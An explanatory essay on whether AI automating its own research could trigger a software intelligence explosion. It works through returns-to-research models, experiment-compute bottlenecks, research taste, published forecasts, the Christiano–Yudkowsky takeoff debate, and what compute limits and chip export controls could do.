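The example leaves out experiments. Suppose that better software supplies more thinking but no more experiments, and that the two combine as in the CES formula, where α is the weight of compute. The condition for a lasting explosion then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

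| σ | Research speed as AI labour grows | Condition for a lasting explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Eventually rises in proportion to labour | r > 1 |
| Equal to 1 | Rises as labour^(1 − α) | r × (1 − α) > 1 |
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | None, because progress always slows in the end |

With equal weights, r has to exceed 2 when σ is 1. If compute's weight is two thirds, r has to exceed 3.

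Here is the company from the example again, with equal weights and with each doubling taking 1.5 times as many papers as the last:

| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only limit | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| σ = 2 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.84 | 1.62 |
| σ = 1 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.25 | 2.39 | 2.53 |
| σ = 0.71 | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.47 | 2.94 | 3.65 |

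At σ = 2, progress slows slightly before it takes off, so a slow start would not rule out an explosion. At σ = 1, each doubling takes 6% longer than the last, because r is 1.7 and would have to be 2 to keep doubling times constant. At σ = 0.71, research can never go faster than about six times its starting speed, while the work needed for each doubling keeps growing. A higher r would only postpone this slowdown. With r = 3, doubling times would shorten for a few doublings and then lengthen again.

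This changes if better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many useful experiments, both inputs double, so research speed doubles too and the top row of the table applies for any value of σ. So σ matters much less than whether useful experiments need less compute as software improves or, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, have to grow with the largest training runs.

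Training adds a delay in every case, since the company has to build its discoveries into a new model before it gets better AI researchers. Eth and Davidson argue that the company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, a two-month run could take a third of the time and still have ten times the effective compute. They expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

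### What the forecasts assume

To estimate r, a researcher can divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers, which gives an r of 4. They don't trust this figure much. The other estimates they cite, from Epoch AI, range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for logic solvers. The estimate for image recognition is 1.4, but the true value could be from 0.8 to 2.4.

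They raise these numbers to allow for gains the estimates miss, such as better ways of using a finished model, and arrive at an r of roughly 1 to 4. Then they halve that range, to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. The halving is a judgement, and it moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to both sides of it. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it.

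Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the loop into a simulation for Forethought in August 2025. They give about a 60% chance that it packs more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it packs in more than ten. Three years of progress means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Their main assumptions are:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Labour at full automation | 30 AI systems per human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast |
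| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x, median 8x |
| r, after allowing for labour's limited weight | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before physical limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten |
| σ between labour and experiment compute | 1 |
| Stock of chips | Fixed |

The initial speed-up is plausible even if σ is below 1. Under the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour makes research 30 times as fast at σ = 1, 10 times at σ = 0.83 and 5 times at σ = 0.71. The median of 8x falls within that range. Later progress depends far more on σ. If research stayed at five times its usual speed for a year, it would yield five years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of ordinary progress to software, so they would count that as two and a half years of AI progress, which is below even the lower mark. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation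 and say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI can already do all the research. In his account, an explosion requires AI both to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't hold back the rest, and to become cheaper to run fast enough to supply a growing workforce. Tadepalli infers how quickly AI takes over tasks from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

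He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published evidence. Automation was fast enough in 85% of the runs, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability.

His best estimate of the returns on efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold. It pools four sources that give very different results. The price of running open models at a fixed level of performance implies an efficiency gain of 3.2x a year. AI laboratories have grown their staff by about 2.4x a year, so this source alone would give returns of 1.4. The part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale implies a gain of only 1.09x a year, and returns of 0.1.

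As Tadepalli points out, the model also omits experiment compute. It therefore estimates whether the supply of AI labour could grow fast enough, but not whether a shortage of experiments would slow that labour down. It also omits AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which would speed progress up.

### Judgement as a multiplier on experiments

Research taste is central to the model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour would speed up research perhaps 15-fold in the model, after which the company would have to wait for chips. A company whose taste is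 five times as good gets five times as much from the same experiment compute.

Lifland gives a condition for an explosion from taste alone. Suppose a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes AI's taste good enough to multiply research effort by 10^M, and the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress keeps accelerating if M is greater than β. Since β is 1/r, this means r × M > 1, with M replacing labour's weight in the σ = 1 case.

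In the group's median simulation from December 2025, taste improves too slowly, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. Lifland's own forecast also allows for new chips and other factors outside the model. He gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance that it would within three. The group has since added the time it takes to train new AIs to its model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulations.

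The evidence for M is weak. The group estimates it from surveys about how much better a company's best researcher is than its median one, combined with data on how fast AI has passed through the human range in other fields. TasteVal measures taste more directly, and the best models have improved quickly on it. But those models also had more training compute than their predecessors, so the trend would overstate M on fixed hardware. The group's model is also sensitive to other inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that one setting, for how quickly time horizons grow, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

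Choosing well among the available ideas also saves only a limited amount of compute. To keep multiplying the value of experiments, AI researchers would have to think of bigger improvements or design smaller tests.

### Gains that came from larger training runs

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that people who estimate r usually credit researchers with gains that came from scaling up training, such as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM.

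The correction could be large enough to decide whether r is above or below 1. If measured efficiency grows 3x a year and research effort grows 2.4x, dividing the logarithms gives an r of about 1.3. But if 1.55x of the yearly gain comes from training an old design with more compute, as at the imaginary laboratory that only scaled up its transformers, researchers are responsible for only 1.94x a year, and r falls to about 0.8. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging its training runs, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

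Eth and Davidson raise a related worry that each increase in hardware may have opened up new easy ideas that nobody could have used before. If hardware were fixed, this would stop, and ideas would get harder to find sooner than we would expect from the historical data.

Ho also sees a reason to raise r. The usual estimates assume that software efficiency grows 3x a year, but he now guesses 10x, which would roughly double r. He can't tell which correction is larger, but on balance he became more sceptical of an explosion. He puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

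The correction matters less if better data produced most of the gains, because a company might keep improving its data without enlarging its training runs. An improvement that grows with scale can also make takeoff more sudden if somebody finds it late. If laboratories had still been using LSTMs in 2023, the first to discover the transformer would have gotten about 350 times as much out of the chips it already had, by Gundlach and colleagues' revised estimate. Ho doubts that many such discoveries remain, since people would probably have made them already, but he can't rule them out.

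### A new kind of AI, and an older dispute

Steven Byrnes expects a discovery of roughly this sort. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he finds small gains in core learning methods since 2018. He takes this as evidence that people working on a machine-learning method soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow.

For language models, this suggests that AI researchers would find few large gains. But Byrnes thinks another kind of AI will replace language models, one that does not get its abilities from training data and needs very little compute to reach human level. If developers make that system efficient as quickly as they did language models, little time will pass between its first impressive results and superintelligence. Small training runs would also make testing very fast, so even a laboratory that worked mostly by trial and error could move quickly.

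Byrnes calls his reading of the history "a big 'if'" and doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence. His conclusion also requires the new system to become efficient before it becomes useful. The first version might need an enormous cluster to do anything impressive, since early versions of a technology often work badly. It could automate some research for a year or more before anyone made it efficient, which would lengthen the takeoff.

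Byrnes loosely associates his premise with Paul Christiano, a researcher who pioneered training AI on human feedback, but Byrnes's conclusion is closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the two men's late-2021 debate. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that whenever people can build something impressive, they could have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, so AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

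Yudkowsky thought some inventions have no useful weaker version. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, was not a larger copy of one that almost flew. He also objected to extending past trends into a period when the researchers themselves change. When people designed chips, density doubled about every year and a half. A mind running a million times as fast would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why doubling should still take as long. Alexander adds that at such speeds other inputs would limit the rate of progress, and in AI research one of those inputs is experiments.

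Christiano was right about the order of events. AI appears to have sped up research at Anthropic well before it could do all of that research itself. This doesn't show how long the mediocre stage will last, and a gradual start is compatible with every row of the table of doublings. His test may also miss a software explosion, because research inside a company could accelerate enormously before the effects appeared in economic statistics. World output would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years, and Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep many useful AI products off the market.

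### Why trial and error need not be slow

Takeoff need not be slow just because researchers find improvements by trial and error, since a low success rate matters little when each test uses little compute. Suppose one laboratory tries changes almost at random, and only 1% of them work. If each test takes one GPU-hour, a success takes 100 GPU-hours on average. Another laboratory reasons so well that half its ideas work, but each test takes 10,000 GPU-hours, so a success takes 20,000 on average. If their successes are equally valuable, the first laboratory makes progress 200 times as fast on the same chips.

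Trial and error also suits machines. Karpathy's agent tested hundreds of changes without a person choosing any of them. A laboratory with enough chips can run a thousand independent tests in the time it takes to run one, whereas the steps of a long argument often have to be done in order. But small tests may give the wrong answer. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones, since some algorithms work only at large scale.

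Ideas can also get harder to find through deliberate reasoning, as in Eth and Davidson's slowing example, which involves no experiments. Progress in a field of pure thought would slow down if its r were 0.6, while a field that relied on blind search could explode if its r were 1.7 and its tests needed less compute as its software improved.

### Who would lead

If experiments limit progress, the company with the most chips for research should lead, and hiring better researchers would help it less. If the limit is judgement, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with better judgement. A company with half its rival's chips that learns three times as much from each experiment would progress about 1.5 times as fast. Its lead could grow if it used its best models for research and kept them private.

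Once AI supplies the judgement, hardware and labour are no longer separate advantages, because the same chips run both the experiments and the AI researchers. Talented people would still matter where they choose better directions than the models do. But an outstanding team with few chips would compete against a rival that could run thousands of copies of its best AI researcher.

New chips also matter more if there is no explosion. When r is below 1, the loop can't sustain itself, but a growing stock of chips can keep it going. If experiments become cheaper along with AI labour, research effort grows with both software and chips, and in the long run

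software growth rate = r/(1 − r) × chip growth rate

where both rates are logarithmic. Suppose a company's research chips grow 2.5x a year. Its software would improve 2.5x a year with an r of 0.5, and about 16x a year with an r of 0.75. Software progress could therefore be very fast without an explosion, but it would slow down if the supply of chips did.

### Limits on compute

A government that wanted to slow takeoff could limit the size of training runs. This would stop the gains from scaling up, but software would keep improving. If efficiency triples every year, after four years a run at the limit will be as good as one 81 times larger would have been at the start. To hold capabilities steady, the government would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and much faster during an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson warn that rapid software progress would make compute thresholds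 outdated for the leading developers. They suggest that companies share measurements of software progress with trusted outsiders and agree not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent one, without extra safeguards.

A limit on the size of training runs might even relieve the shortage of experiments. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, companies can run more near-frontier experiments if training runs stay the same size while research budgets grow. They can also move chips from training to research.

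If experiments are the bottleneck, limiting experiment compute would slow research more directly. The limit would have to cover a company's total experiment compute, because many of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed only small experiments. It would also have to include the chips that run AI systems doing research, or companies would use more AI reasoning in place of experiments. Inspectors would need to tell thousands of small runs apart from ordinary work for customers, which is much harder than spotting one enormous training run.

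Tadepalli suggests slowing efficiency gains instead, since an explosion can't happen without them in his model. At his central estimate, reducing the returns on efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent one. But his 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 60%. A government could not set these returns directly, so it would have to restrict the research that produces them.

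Chip export controls affect every use of compute. Barnett expected them to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. While people do the research, a country can partly make up for missing chips with its own researchers. Suppose controls leave a country with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have. With equal weights and σ = 1, its research would run at 32% of normal speed. If AI systems did all the research, the country would also lose nine tenths of its researchers, because they run on chips, and its speed would fall to 10% whatever the value of σ. Automation therefore makes chip controls more powerful even if judgement is the bottleneck, unless the country can copy the leader's methods.

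Controls take time to work because they stop new purchases but leave existing chips where they are. If an explosion took only a few months, controls that began at the same time would have almost no effect on it. The outcome would depend mostly on how many chips each country already had.
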